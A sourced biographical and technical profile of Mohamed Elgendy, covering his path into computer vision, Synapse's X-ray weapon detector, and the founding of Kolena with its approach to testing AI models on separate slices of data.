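# Mohamed Elgendy: from computer vision engineering to founding Kolena

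## How did Mohamed Elgendy come to work in computer vision?

Mohamed Elgendy, an engineer and author from Egypt, is the co-founder and chief executive of Kolena, a San Francisco software company. Kolena started in 2021 with tools for testing AI models, and by 2026 it was selling AI that automates work with business documents. Elgendy previously specialized in computer vision, the branch of AI that extracts information from images. He came to it fairly late, after a degree in biomedical engineering, an MBA and several years in ordinary software jobs.

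The dates below come from The Org's *Mohamed Elgendy*, a profile on a site of company organisation charts, which names no source for them.

| Years | Employer | Role |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2009 | Independence Blue Cross, a health insurer | Senior software engineer |
| 2009–2010 | Aspen Dental Management | Lead software engineer |
| 2010–2013 | Yale University | Senior technical program manager |
| 2013–2015 | Twilio | Senior engineering manager |
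| 2015–2018 | Amazon | Senior engineering manager |
| 2018–2020 | Synapse Technology | Head of engineering |
| 2020 | Rakuten | Vice president of engineering, AI platform |
| 2021 onward | Kolena | Co-founder and chief executive |

Most of the account of how and why Elgendy moved between these jobs comes from one interview he gave in March 2021 to Datacast, James Le's podcast about people who work with data.

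### How an image model learns, and how engineers score it

A computer stores a picture as a grid of numbers, with one number per pixel for a grey image and three for a colour one. An image model is a program that takes in those numbers and puts out an answer, such as "gun" or "no gun" for an X-ray of a bag. It computes the answer with a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic steps with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Nobody sets the weights by hand. They usually start out random, so an untrained model's answers are no better than guesses.

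To train the model, people first label many images with the right answers. A program then runs a small batch of those images through the network, compares the outputs with the labels and measures the mismatch as a single number, the error. For each weight, it calculates whether a slight increase would raise or lower the error, then shifts the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. The program repeats this with new batches, and after many thousands of rounds the outputs mostly match the labels.

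That match alone proves little, because a network with millions of weights can memorise its training images. Engineers therefore keep some labelled images out of training and use them as a test set to score the model.

In the 2010s, the usual neural network for images was the convolutional neural network, or CNN. It slides small filters across the image, often grids of just 3 × 3 weights, and each filter produces a high number wherever the patch beneath it matches a pattern such as an edge. Later layers filter those results again, combining edges into corners and corners into parts of objects. A 3 × 3 filter on a grey image needs only nine weights, whatever the image's size, while a single unit in a plain network needs one weight per pixel, or a million for a 1,000 × 1,000 image.

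An image classifier gives one answer for the whole picture. Object detection is harder because the model has to find each object, draw a box around it and name it. One common approach is to propose many regions that might contain an object, score each region for each kind of object, then delete the boxes that largely overlap a higher-scoring box of the same kind. A box usually counts as correct if it has the right label and overlaps enough with the box a person drew. Typically, the area the two boxes share must be at least half the total area they cover.

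People tend to make mistakes when scoring a model. In a made-up test set of 1,000 X-ray images, 20 show a gun. The model flags 25 images, of which 15 show a gun and 10 are harmless, so it misses five guns.

- Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right. The model got 15 guns and 970 harmless bags right, so its accuracy is 985/1,000, or 98.5%.
- Precision is the share of flagged images that deserved it: 15/25, or 60%.
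- Recall is the share of real guns that the model found: 15/20, or 75%.

A model that never flags anything would get all 980 harmless bags right and score 98% accuracy, with a recall of zero. When the target is rare, a useful model and a useless one have nearly the same accuracy. Screeners also care about the false alarm rate, here ten harmless bags out of 980, or about 1%. A detector gives each finding a confidence score, and engineers choose the cut-off above which it raises an alarm. If they lower the cut-off, the model catches more guns but usually flags more harmless bags too.

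### From medical equipment to software

Elgendy studied at Cairo University in the early 2000s. After his first year of engineering, he chose biomedical over computer engineering because, he told Datacast, it was closer to applications, combining hardware and software for medicine. Students like him went into operating rooms with physicians, watched how they worked and looked for ways to help them diagnose. AI User Conference's speaker biography, *Mohammed Elgendy*, and The Org both list the same degree, a B.S. in systems and biomedical engineering. This is weak confirmation, since speakers often write their own biographies.

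Elgendy then worked in Egypt for about three years. He found that medical equipment companies in the Middle East mostly sold, supported and maintained machines, and much less often built new ones. He wanted to build, and concluded that he had to leave the region.

In the United States, Elgendy chose an MBA over a master's in engineering because he wanted a wider view than "heads-down building" had given him. He took the MBA at Nova Southeastern University, according to The Org. He went into software engineering because it was the quickest way to get a job. Elgendy said he was not picky about the industry but kept landing in medicine. As the table shows, he worked first for a health insurer and then for a dental company, where he worked on a platform for managing practices across the country.

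Around this time he took up business analysis, the job of finding out what customers need, writing it down as requirements and taking those to the engineers. He learned new things by building something with them and sharing the result, because producing something exposed the gaps in his understanding. To learn business analysis, he wrote a book about it, working three to four hours a night after his day job.

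This led to two books, both published in 2014 by Outskirts Press, a self-publishing firm. *3D Business Analyst* (Elgendy, 2014) combines business analysis with project management and lean six sigma, a set of techniques for reducing waste and defects in a process. Its 247 pages include templates, interview questions and an introduction to SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The shorter *Business Analysis For Beginners* (2014) offers readers a start in the profession in four weeks.

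Both books present Elgendy as the founder of Elgendy Consulting, a training firm with clients in the United States, Europe and North Africa. The January book describes them as Fortune 500 companies, and the December book as Fortune 100 companies. The Org's list of Elgendy's employers doesn't include the firm, and Outskirts Press takes its book details from the author, so Elgendy is the only source for the claims about clients.

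### Twilio and a language product

Elgendy was a technical program manager at Yale, and unsure about managing people, when he got the chance to become an engineering manager at Twilio. Twilio sells software that other companies build into their own programs to make phone calls and send texts. Elgendy told Datacast that with the job he moved to the San Francisco Bay Area, became a people manager, and switched from general software to machine learning.

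The last of these took a while. He first ran an infrastructure team that built internal tools, then joined a team that built tools for machine learning. The main product he named from that period is Twilio Understand, which turned free text into structured data and judged its sentiment. According to UC Today's *Meet Twilio Understand* (2017), a business could train the software on its own customers' language and connect it to text messages, voice calls, Facebook Messenger or Amazon's Alexa. A call centre could then ask callers an open question and route each call by the answer instead of using a keypad menu.

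The Org lists Elgendy as leaving Twilio in 2015, but Twilio's *All Stories from SIGNAL 2017* (2017) still listed Understand as "coming soon" in May 2017. That October, it was in developer preview, an early release for programmers to try. Either Elgendy worked on an early version about two years before customers saw it, or one of the dates is wrong. The first explanation seems more likely, but neither source confirms it.

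Through this work, he realised that natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text and speech, did not excite him.

### Amazon: the think tank and the course

Elgendy also started at Amazon outside computer vision, managing engineers on Kindle, the company's e-reading business. He wanted to move into vision, but there was no post for him, so he pitched Amazon's leadership a computer vision "think tank", a small group of specialists who would move between departments and solve whatever vision problems they found. Leadership liked the idea enough that he began assembling a team of four or five people.

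Finding even that many was hard, because machine learning engineers were scarce both inside and outside Amazon. Elgendy went to Machine Learning University, the company's internal school, and started a three-month computer vision course for Amazon engineers. He aimed for 25 to 30 students and planned to recruit the best of those who wanted to join the team, which had places for about one student in six.

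*Mohamed Elgendy*, an author page from his later publisher, Manning, supports the outline. It says he built and managed a central AI team that served as a deep learning think tank for groups such as Amazon Web Services (cloud computing) and Amazon Go (shops without checkouts). It also credits him with the university's curriculum on deep learning for vision. Publishers usually get such text from the author, though, and Amazon has not confirmed any of it in the sources at hand. It is unknown how many students went on to join the team or what problems the team solved.

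The course material was not public at the time. According to KDnuggets' *Accelerated Computer Vision* (2020), Amazon limited the school's online courses to its employees until 2020, and a computer vision class was among the first it opened to everyone. It is unclear whether that class drew on Elgendy's.

Elgendy said he does not enjoy the act of teaching or writing, and does both because they improve his own understanding. A practitioner can get by on knowing that one network design works better than another, but a teacher needs to be able to explain why, because someone in a class of engineers will ask.

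He called Amazon "a second college", mostly for its management habits. Staff there write memos in place of slide presentations, and in Elgendy's view a written page forces the author to have real details. He also took away these three rules:

- *Customer obsession.* In a meeting, ask early on whether the plan serves customers or only pleases some business leader.
- *Working backward.* Start from the customer or the goal and plan in reverse, which exposes any work that does not lead there.
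- *Disagree and commit.* Anyone of any rank may object while a question is open. Once someone has decided, and the decision need not be democratic, everybody carries it out.

Elgendy said that he has applied these rules everywhere since, but this is his own account, and there is none from the people he managed. The course does at least fit the second rule, because he started from the team he needed and worked back to a class that could supply it.

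Outside these jobs he studied and taught online. The Org lists three Nanodegrees, short vocational programmes from the online school Udacity, in deep learning, artificial intelligence and autonomous flight. Datacast adds work with Intel on autonomous drones, teaching content for Udacity's AI programme, and Mowgly, an educational platform with courses of study by industry experts.

### *Deep Learning for Vision Systems*

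Elgendy left Amazon in 2018 for Synapse, to build software that spots weapons in airport X-ray images. That year he was considering a graduate degree in computer vision. Then Manning, a publisher of programming books, asked him to write a book, and he decided that writing it would be a more practical way to study the subject than going back to school. The 480-page book came out in October 2020, after two years of writing and six months of editing.

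In the preface, part of Manning's *front matter* for the book, Elgendy explains why he wrote it. As a beginner, he had wanted one volume to take him "from point A to point Z" but could not find it. He wanted it to teach him how to build a complete vision application with neural networks and how to read research papers comfortably enough to turn them into working code.

Elgendy's *Deep Learning for Vision Systems* requires intermediate Python and no mathematics beyond high school algebra. Its ten chapters progress from a single artificial neuron to networks that generate images, and most end in a project. In the chapter on object detection, the reader trains a detector for a self-driving car in seven steps, from building the model to making predictions with it. Chapter 4, on scoring, opens with the question "Is accuracy the best metric for evaluating a model?" and then covers precision, recall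 and the F-score, which combines those two into a single number, about 67% in the bag example above. The same question about accuracy later became the starting point of Elgendy's company.

His favourite is chapter 5, where he demonstrates the second skill. For each of a series of well-known CNNs, he picks out the useful points from the research, shows how to implement the network and explains how it improved on the one before. Elgendy spoke of six networks, but Manning's *Advanced CNN architectures*, the opening of the chapter, lists five. He may have counted Inception and GoogLeNet, which share a section, as two.

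The sequence is a good short history of the field. LeNet, from the 1990s, read handwritten digits and set the basic pattern of alternating filter layers with layers that shrink the image. AlexNet, in 2012, was much larger, and Dive into Deep Learning's *Modern Convolutional Neural Networks* describes it as the first large-scale network to beat conventional methods on a large vision challenge. VGGNet made the design more regular by repeating blocks of 3 × 3 filters. Two such filters in a row cover the same 5 × 5 patch as a single 5 × 5 filter, but use 18 weights instead of 25.

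Inception runs filters of several sizes side by side so that one layer can pick up both small and large features, and it first compresses the data to reduce computation. GoogLeNet is the full network built from these modules. ResNet addressed the difficulty of training very deep networks by adding shortcuts that carry a block's input *x* around the block and add it to the output, giving *F*(*x*) + *x*. The block then only has to learn a correction to *x*, and it can leave *x* unchanged if no correction is needed. This let researchers train networks of more than a hundred layers.

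It is unclear how many copies the book has sold. Founder Lodge's *Kolena*, an entry in a startup directory, lists "over 20,000 copies sold" beside Elgendy's name but gives no source. Manning, the publisher, gives no sales figure on its author page or its sales page for *Deep Learning for Vision Systems*. The number may well be right, but it reads like a line from Elgendy's own profile.

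## What did Elgendy's team build for airport security at Synapse?

Synapse Technology, which Elgendy joined in 2018, built Syntech ONE, an add-on for existing X-ray machines. It marks suspected weapons in bags. Three MIT alumni, Ian Cinnamon, Bruno Faviero and Simanta Gautam, founded the company in Palo Alto, California, in 2016. According to MIT Technology Review's *Training AI to Keep Public Spaces Safer*, the company grew out of Cinnamon's undergraduate research, which showed that airport screeners are prone to fatigue and distraction.

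Elgendy told Datacast that he joined Synapse right after its seed round, a startup's first substantial investment. He is usually described as head of engineering, but Inknowvation's company profile, *Synapse Technology Corporation*, lists him as director of product and engineering. He may have held the two titles at different times. Both were senior management roles at a small firm, which had 25 to 49 employees according to the profile.

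Work on the detector began before Elgendy arrived. In the October 2017 slides *Deep Learning-Based Computer Vision for Threat Detection*, Faviero (2017) described models for detecting firearms and sharp objects. By then, Synapse was working with Sandia, a US national laboratory, and the X-ray machine maker Rapiscan. Elgendy's account is mostly about the later work of turning a prototype into a product that the company could manufacture and maintain. It is unclear how much of the detection software he designed himself.

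### How Syntech ONE worked

Screening bags well is hard for people. Faviero wrote in Uniting Aviation's *Artificial intelligence* that screeners have about 2.5 seconds to study the contents before the bag is fully in view, and the next bag may follow immediately. Their performance starts to decline after ten minutes. They also tend to miss things they rarely see, such as guns.

Syntech ONE added a second check to each bag:

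1. The X-ray machine sends beams through the bag. Steel blocks more of the beam than cloth does, and the machine turns these differences into a picture, with false colours for different kinds of material.
2. A separate computer receives the picture. Peter Kant, who became Synapse's chief executive in January 2019, told Defense Daily that the software plugged in outside the X-ray machine, which avoided each manufacturer's proprietary interface.
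3. A neural network searches the picture for prohibited items. Faviero wrote that AI can do this in under 0.2 seconds, using material and density as well as shape. In one example, the network flagged a knife by its sharp tip, its metal content, its tapering edge and the bracket that held the blade.
4. A monitor beside the machine shows the picture with boxes around the suspicious areas.
5. The screener looks at every image, with or without boxes, and decides what to do about the bag.

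The second step let an airport keep its old machines. CASRA's *Report on Commercial AI Systems* (2023), a survey by a Swiss security research centre, explains that such add-ons usually connect to the video cable between the X-ray machine and its screen. An add-on connected this way uses only the picture made for human viewers, not any other measurements the machine holds.

The extra monitor may have slowed operators down and led them to miss items. Faviero's article warns that adding even one screen to a machine with two camera angles can have these effects. Kant described the software as running on the operator's own monitor, so some installations may have avoided the problem.

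Flat X-ray images are also hard to search. A pistol's outline is much less familiar from the end than from the side, and a laptop lying over it can hide part of the shape. Vendors repeatedly told CASRA that awkward angles and overlapping objects reduced detection. A second view helps because an object hidden from one side is often visible from another. Synapse was already using several views in 2017 to reduce false alarms.

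Faviero expected screeners to hand work over to the AI in stages. At first it would only point things out, then it would take over certain items completely. Later it would clear some low-risk bags by itself, and eventually people would see only the bags it was unsure about, which he put at under 5%. Syntech ONE was at an early stage, with a person still looking at every image.

### Installing machines that were never online

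The airport units had no internet connection, which Elgendy said made them hard to install, maintain and upgrade. Engineers could not read error messages or update the model remotely, so someone with permission to enter the secure area had to go to the machine. The neural network also had to run on a computer at the checkpoint rather than in a data centre.

Cinnamon described one such fault in an interview with Apex (2023), the satellite company he went on to run. The system at Tokyo's Narita airport shut down every few days, which the team blamed on a software bug. The shutdowns became more frequent, and after a long investigation the team found that faulty off-the-shelf parts were letting the graphics processors overheat, and a safety cut-out was switching them off. Cinnamon believed the cut-out was days from failing, which could have started a fire. Synapse later built custom hardware,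 though he attributed that to customers' security requirements.

The founders spent three months at Narita in 2018, working 12-hour days at two desks between the X-ray machines. They talked to screeners and adjusted the system. This is a good way to improve a prototype, but a company cannot do it for every machine it sells.

Elgendy had to make the units consistent in quality and accuracy. Synapse had been producing one or two a month and needed 20 or 30 a week, an increase of at least fortyfold. Hardware suppliers gathered the components, and X-ray companies installed and maintained the units at customers' sites. Elgendy worked on the hardware himself and said that his biomedical engineering degree helped.

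The X-ray manufacturer Astrophysics also built Synapse Technology's software into a new machine intended for places such as schools and government buildings, so no separate add-on was needed.

Elgendy said the company needed 20 to 30 machines a week, but he did not say that it reached that rate. Synapse reported a total of more than 10 million bags in May 2019 and more than 15 million that August, or about 51,000 a day between the two reports. If a busy airport lane screens 200 bags an hour for 15 hours a day, 17 lanes could have handled that volume. Courthouses and schools are much quieter, so the real number of machines was probably higher. Still, this rough estimate suggests dozens of busy machines, not the thousand or more a year that 20 to 30 a week would add up to.

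### From a few thousand images to 25 million

The founders made their first images in a garage. They built a replica checkpoint at a rented house, ran thousands of screenings, and sometimes invited gun shop owners to bring in firearms. By Elgendy's account, the company then had a warehouse with six or seven X-ray machines, and staff bought guns, knives and other items to scan. This gave them a few thousand images, enough to train and deploy a first model.

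Deployment then supplied far more data than staging had. The company stored the images from working checkpoints and had millions within six months. By Elgendy's count, it had 25 million when he left. In a January 2020 press release, Synapse Technology (2020) reported more than 24 million bags processed, which gives his number some support, though both figures come from inside the company. Elgendy did not explain how the company got images out of machines that were never online.

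Nearly all passengers' bags are harmless, so the 25 million images contained few guns. They can teach a model what an ordinary bag looks like, which helps reduce false alarms. For more examples of weapons, a company has to keep staging scans or make synthetic images, for instance by merging a picture of a gun into a picture of a harmless bag. Synapse Technology (2019) held a patent on generating synthetic image data. CASRA warns that merging can leave faint traces in the picture, which the model may learn to spot instead of the weapon.

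Weapon images are still scarce. Bordoloi (2026) reported in *DHS Unveils Synthetic X-Ray Dataset to Advance AI-Powered Airport Screening* that the US Department of Homeland Security had released a set of just 250 synthetic images for developers.

Synapse also had an offshore team label the images, and gave them secured access to its data. Elgendy worked closely with the team. He gave them the list of labels, showed them examples and taught them how to apply the labels. Whenever the list changed, they had to label the data again. He said labelling sounds simple, but the more a team learns about its problem, the more it revises its labelling strategy.

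For example, if labellers first draw boxes only around whole guns, and the company later decides to detect detached slides (the upper part of a pistol), every old image of a loose slide now has the wrong label. If those images are in the training data, the model learns from them to ignore slides. If they are in the test set, correctly detecting a slide counts as a false alarm.

### Airports, courthouses and air bases

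Cinnamon called Narita the company's first customer, but MIT Technology Review describes the work there and in Stockholm as pilots. The first aviation order came from Osaka. Synapse Technology announced the deal in February 2019 in *KIX Airport Enters 5 Year Agreement to Deploy Syntech ONE* (2019), and Defense Daily reported that it covered several passenger lanes at an undisclosed price. By autumn 2019, airports in San Jose, California, and in France and the Netherlands were also using the system, according to MIT Technology Review.

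Kant expected more business at first from prisons, government buildings and schools, where the main worry is weapons. Synapse tested the system at a courthouse in Palm Beach County, Florida. Kant also said the US Transportation Security Administration, which runs airport screening, had evaluated it at a live checkpoint, but he gave no results.

The US Air Force awarded Synapse a research contract in April 2019 to detect improvised explosive devices at base checkpoints. In August, Synapse Technology (2019) announced a second contract, which covered deployment as well as development and included detecting weapons and sharp objects. Inknowvation lists one Air Force award from that year, for $1.55 million. In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that backs technology for US intelligence agencies, first invested in the company in June 2019, according to IQT's *Portfolio Category*. In January 2020, Homeland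 Security hired Synapse to adapt its software to CT scanners, which produce 3D images of bags.

These contracts show that public bodies thought the product was worth paying for or trying, but not how many weapons it detected. *Synapse Technology Corporation*, a Stanford teaching case (Shaw, Cinnamon and Jedras, 2021), lists measuring and explaining the return on investment among the company's challenges.

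Cinnamon's best evidence is a phone call he says he received after the company's sale. The director of a major international airport told him that the system had caught a passenger with a firearm that the screener had missed. Cinnamon did not name the airport or the director.

### Was the detection rate really above 99%?

In a May 2019 press release, Synapse Technology (2019) claimed to detect more than 99% of firearms, with false alarm rates in the field of 0.01% for firearms and 0.3% for sharp objects. If those rates are per bag, a lane that screens 3,000 bags a day would have only about nine false alarms a day for sharp objects and about one every three days for firearms.

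These are the company's own figures, and it left out most of what a reader would need to judge them. It gave no detection rate for knives. Without one, the low false alarm rate for sharp objects means little, because a high alarm threshold could have produced it. Faviero warned in his article that a system with no false alarms is probably missing things.

The release also omits the number of test weapons. A detector that finds 99% of guns has about a 5% chance of finding 300 in a row. A tester would therefore need roughly 300 straight successes to be fairly confident that the true rate is above 99%. The guns would also have to vary in type, angle and surrounding clutter, since 300 scans of one pistol lying flat would prove little. A detector with a high average can still do badly in particular conditions, as a failed demonstration with a gun in an empty bin showed.

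It is also hard to measure a detection rate in the field, because nobody can count the guns that both the model and the screener missed, although screeners can count the harmless bags that set off an alarm. Faviero's article sensibly advises buyers to ask for separate field and laboratory rates, the period they cover and the number of images they are based on, but his own company's release doesn't include this information.

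There was no common test to settle the matter in 2019, as Britain and the EU only adopted their first certification process for these systems around 2023. CASRA asked vendors for their rates and concluded that the answers were not comparable, because each vendor had used its own set of items. Rapiscan, which by then owned Synapse's platform, reported detecting at least 90% of guns and at least 80% of knives, with false alarms below 10%. These figures are limits, so they don't contradict the 2019 claim, and CASRA does not identify the software behind them. But they are far more modest than that claim and closer to what I would expect a buyer to rely on.

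MIT Technology Review also reported that, in a simulation, untrained people using the company's system found significantly more threats than trained screeners without it. The article doesn't give the number of participants, the hidden items or the scores. Faviero made the same claim in general terms in the May 2019 release, again without data.

The comparison also varied both the training and the tool. To separate their effects, the experimenters would have needed to test untrained people without the tool and trained screeners with it. If the bags held mostly guns and knives, which the model was built to find, a beginner could do well by trusting the boxes. Bags with items the model was not built to find would have been a fairer test of whether training still mattered. The result is plausible, but it is not a reason for an airport to stop training its staff.

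### Did Palantir or Rapiscan buy Synapse?

Both companies seem to have bought something. Cinnamon says he sold Synapse to Palantir, which makes data analysis software for governments and companies. Simon & Schuster's author page for Madeline Hart, Synapse's former head of business development, also names Palantir as the buyer. Van Praet, in *Apex*, dates the sale to 2020, and according to Faviero's Wellfound profile, he moved to Palantir as a product manager that year.

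In June 2020, however, Rapiscan Systems' *Rapiscan Continues Innovation Leadership with Acquisition of Advanced Artificial Intelligence (AI) Technology* announced the purchase of an AI platform from Synapse, not of the company itself. Most likely, Rapiscan took the X-ray product and Palantir took the company and at least some of its staff. Palantir may also have received some of the technology, since Cinnamon recalls applying "our AI platform" to satellite images there.

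Neither price is public. OSI Systems' *Form 10-K* (2020), the annual report of Rapiscan's parent, records a total of $8.9 million for four unnamed acquisitions in the year ending June 2020. If the Synapse platform was one of them, it cost less than that.

Elgendy did not follow the founders to Palantir. He recalled that after the acquisition he began sketching a product for testing machine learning models, then paused when the pandemic hit and took a job at Rakuten, the Japanese internet company. Palantir appears in summaries of his career because it bought his former employer.

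## Why did Elgendy found Kolena, and how did it test AI models?

Elgendy traces Kolena to a failed live demonstration of the Synapse weapon detector. He told Silicon Republic, a technology news site, that the team's new model had 99% accuracy but missed a gun in an otherwise empty bin during the demonstration. An earlier version that scored 97.2% handled that case better and needed tuning only for "less important scenarios". Elgendy concluded that the lower-scoring model was better for the customer. He said the team would have noticed this within minutes if it had scored each situation separately.

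Gordon Hart, Synapse's head of product and later a co-founder of Kolena, gave a fuller account on Earley Information Science's podcast *Beyond Aggregate Metrics* (2023). Synapse had just installed its latest model at a US airport. The security director started with what was meant to be an easy test, sending a prop gun through the scanner in the middle of an empty bin. Plastic bins are almost transparent to X-rays, so the gun was easy to see, but the model missed it. The same model could usually find loose .22 bullets in a backpack full of electronics.

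Hart gave the score as 99.5% recall on hundreds of thousands of handgun images, not 99% accuracy. Neither man named the airport or gave a date, and both were promoting a product that the story helps sell. Still, Hart's explanation is specific and not very flattering. Synapse's attempts to reduce false alarms in similar scenes had made the model miss guns there.

### How a score of 99% can hide the problem

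The numbers in this table are invented, except the two overall percentages, which match Elgendy's. Every image shows a gun, so the share of guns found is the recall, which is probably what Elgendy meant by accuracy.

| Situation | Images | New model finds | Old model finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun in an empty bin | 100 | 40 (40%) | 98 (98%) |
| All other guns | 9,900 | 9,860 (99.6%) | 9,622 (97.2%) |
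| Total | 10,000 | 9,900 (99%) | 9,720 (97.2%) |

The new model finds 58 fewer guns in empty bins but 238 more elsewhere, a net gain of 180. Only 100 of the images, or 1%, show empty bins, so missing every gun in them would lower a model's score by just one percentage point. Even then, the new model would have scored 98.6%, well ahead of the old one.

Which model has the higher recall depends on the mix of images. If *w* is the share of guns that lie in empty bins, the new model's recall is 0.40*w* + 0.996(1 − *w*) and the old model's is 0.98*w* + 0.972(1 − *w*). The two are equal when *w* is about 4%, and above that the old model finds more guns.

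The old model may not have been better for the customer. In this example, it misses 280 guns and the new model misses 100. Most of those 280 are among other objects, where a screener needs the most help. A screener would probably spot a gun alone in a bin without software, and a smuggler is unlikely to leave one there. The stronger objection to the new model is that a customer who sees it fail the easiest test has good reason to doubt its other results. In any case, the team needed to know about the weakness before the demonstration, when it could still have retrained the new model.

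### Rakuten and the start of Kolena

Elgendy spent 2020 as vice president of engineering for Rakuten's AI platform. He told Datacast that his team combined open-source components with Rakuten's own infrastructure to build a system for developing and running models. He also used the job to try out the idea he had sketched after Synapse's sale. The team compared several ways of testing models, and by the end of the year he estimated that good testing could save "up to more than 50%" of the time spent on experiments.

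That phrase doesn't make clear whether half was typical or the best case, and Elgendy did not explain how the team measured it. But the reasoning makes sense. An engineer who knows only that a model scores 90% has to guess whether it needs more data, a more complex design or faster processors. If most of the errors occur in dim light, the engineer can start by collecting images taken in dim light.

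Elgendy started Kolena in January 2021 with his lead engineer at Rakuten, who had also come from Synapse. He did not tell Datacast the engineer's name, but it was probably Andrew Shi, since Hart's account suggests that Hart went to work for Synapse's buyer. Elgendy became chief executive, Shi chief technology officer and Hart chief product officer.

On its page about Kolena, the investor SignalFire lists the founders as Elgendy, Hart and Bruno Faviero, the Synapse co-founder, and leaves out Shi. Faviero may have been involved early on, or the page may be wrong, but Elgendy consistently names Shi and Hart in interviews.

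SignalFire led Kolena's $6 million seed round, so it had a reason to describe demand as strong. It wrote in *Kolena and why we need industrial-strength tools for AI testing* (2023) that customers wanted the product before Kolena had built it. It said these customers had many people testing models by hand, and some had considered making their own dashboards but found the work too complex.

On 26 September 2023, Kolena announced a further $15 million in a Series A, the round that usually follows the seed. Lobby Capital led it, and SignalFire, Bloomberg Beta, 11.2 Capital and Zero Prime Ventures also took part, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI and machine learning model testing startup Kolena raises $15M* (2023). The two rounds raised $21 million in total.

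### How the testing product worked

Kolena's customers brought their own models, and its software helped them organise and compare test results. Data Phoenix, a technology newsletter, reported that they did not have to upload the models or datasets themselves. An X-ray company could have used the product like this:

1. *Split the test set.* The team records facts about each image, such as the type of weapon and the number of other objects in the bin. The software uses these to divide the images into test cases. In Kolena's *Quality Standard*, a page of its documentation, the example is a set of face photographs divided by race or age.
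2. *Score each test case.* The team chooses measures such as precision and recall. It can also add one that reflects the purpose of the product, such as collision risk for a robot.
3. *Compare versions.* The software shows the scores of the old and new models for each case, so a fall from 98% to 40% on empty bins stands out even if the total has risen.
4. *Look for gaps in coverage.* The team checks its cases against the situations it expects in use. If it has 4,000 images of guns in suitcases and only six of guns in empty bins, it needs more of the latter before it can judge the model there.
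5. *Decide whether to release.* The team sets its criteria in advance. It might require a minimum score in every case, give important cases more weight or reject any model that gets worse in a critical one.

In the last step, a person still has to decide what is acceptable for the product. Elgendy acknowledged in MLOps Community's *What is AI Quality?* (2024) that people often get a score and do not know whether it is good.

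Kolena engineer Mark Chen used the third step to compare the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. Data Phoenix reported that Chen tested them on a public set of questions about passages of text and split the results by the passages' source. The June version did better on passages from Wikipedia and worse on those from every other source. Chen thought this could be a sensible tradeoff for ChatGPT, whose users often ask about topics Wikipedia covers, but said the test could not show whether OpenAI had tuned the model for it.

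Kolena also encouraged customers to test the whole product, because a better component can make the final result worse. Hart described a warning system for cars in which one model detected pedestrians, a second tracked them between video frames and a third determined whether they were about to cross. An improved first model detected more people in the distance and at the edges of the picture, but the full system then did worse on the people who mattered most, those close to the car and crossing or about to cross.

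### Where the comparison with software testing breaks down

Elgendy describes this method as unit testing for machine learning. In ordinary software, a unit test checks one small piece of code. If a function adds 10% tax to a price, a programmer can give it 100 and check that it returns 110. A regression test repeats such checks after every change to catch anything that has stopped working.

Kolena uses a test case in place of the small piece of code. Hart said that after the empty-bin failure, a team might collect about 500 images of guns alone in bins and run every later model on them. Automation makes this practical for small teams. In Cerebral Valley's newsletter interview *Kolena aims to redefine quality standards in ML*, Elgendy said that one customer, Plus One Robotics, built and tested more than 20 models a week with only one or two machine learning engineers.

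A test case isolates a group of images, but no part of the network handles only that group. A programmer can often repair the tax function without changing the rest of the program. In an image model, the same weights process every bag, so training that improves results on one kind of bag can worsen them on another. This makes regression tests more useful for models than for most software, but it also makes the faults harder to fix.

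A pass also means less for an AI model than for ordinary code. The tax function will keep returning 110, but a detector that finds 100 guns out of 100 may miss the next one. According to a text from Packt, a technical publisher, the normal standard for a software company is no known defects, which few useful image models could meet. Microsoft's *Testing Data Science and MLOps Code* uses "unit test" only for checks on the code around a model, such as whether the model accepts the right inputs and whether training changes its weights, and not for measuring accuracy.

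Elgendy accepts at least part of this objection. He told Cerebral Valley that machine learning, unlike traditional software, is "non-deterministic", and that some uncertainty remains even after extensive testing. A trained detector normally gives the same answer for the same image, so the uncertainty with a product like Synapse's is mainly about new images.

Kolena was less careful in its marketing. In *How to Prevent Costly ML Model Failures Through Rigorous Testing*, the company told readers that fixing a bug and adding a test case for it means "you've solved the problem once and for all". The test can only show that the problem has returned, and someone then has to retrain the model. Developers who keep adjusting models until one passes the same 500 images may also end up with a model that does worse on new ones.

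### Independent evidence on misleading averages

Before Kolena existed, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues described the basic problem in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. Their example was a cancer detector that scores well overall but consistently misses a rare, aggressive subtype. They called this hidden stratification and, in the version published in 2020, attributed it to an incomplete description of the important variation in a dataset. If cases are labeled only "cancer", nobody can calculate a separate score for the subtype.

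Kolena recommends this paper to customers in its documentation, and Elgendy did not claim to have invented the remedy. He told Datacast that teams with mature testing already split their test sets into small slices, and that he had adopted the practice at Amazon, Synapse and Rakuten. Kolena mostly made a known method easier to use. His account of Synapse doesn't quite match the founding story, in which the company had relied on the overall score, though the team may have changed its practice after the demonstration.

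High averages still mislead people about much newer models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 language models on 544 questions that most people can answer, grouped into families of four similar questions. The best five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and similar questions.

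A stricter rule was bound to lower the score. A model with an independent 97% chance of being right each time will get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time. The test also used questions that at least one of five models had failed in four tries, so the results do not show how often models fail in everyday use. The breakdown of errors supports Elgendy more directly, because 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. A customer who wanted a model to read images would learn more from that figure than from the overall score.

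The study also points to a weakness in scoring each situation once. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so a 97% score on one test case can still hide unreliable behaviour. A tester would have to repeat the questions and vary their wording within each case.

### What makes the method difficult

Someone has to think of the right cases to test. Synapse had a filing cabinet with thousands of knives and thought its coverage was good, but they were all cheap knives, whose blades extend only partway into the handle. The model had come to rely on that feature, so it did badly on better knives, whose metal runs the full length of the handle. Hart said the team discovered this only in the field. Splitting its images by handle construction would not have revealed the problem, because the team had no images of the better knives.

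Synapse had more success with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that contributed most to a model's answer. The maps showed that the gun detector relied heavily on the trigger, which gave the team a useful test case before a customer found it. The team then scanned guns with the trigger removed or covered, confirmed that the model often missed them, and added such images to the training data. Hart said this made the model more robust without making it worse elsewhere.

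Hart advises listing the important situations before starting a project, then splitting the data by whatever the team has already recorded, such as time of day, weather or location. The team also turns failures in the field into regression tests. This is sensible, but a customer still experiences the first failure before the team can add a regression test for it. Google Health's eye-screening model rejected more than 20% of images in use because of their quality. In its marketing article, Kolena argued that Google Health could have avoided this trouble by testing the model on dim and low-resolution pictures, though the need for such tests is much easier to see afterwards.

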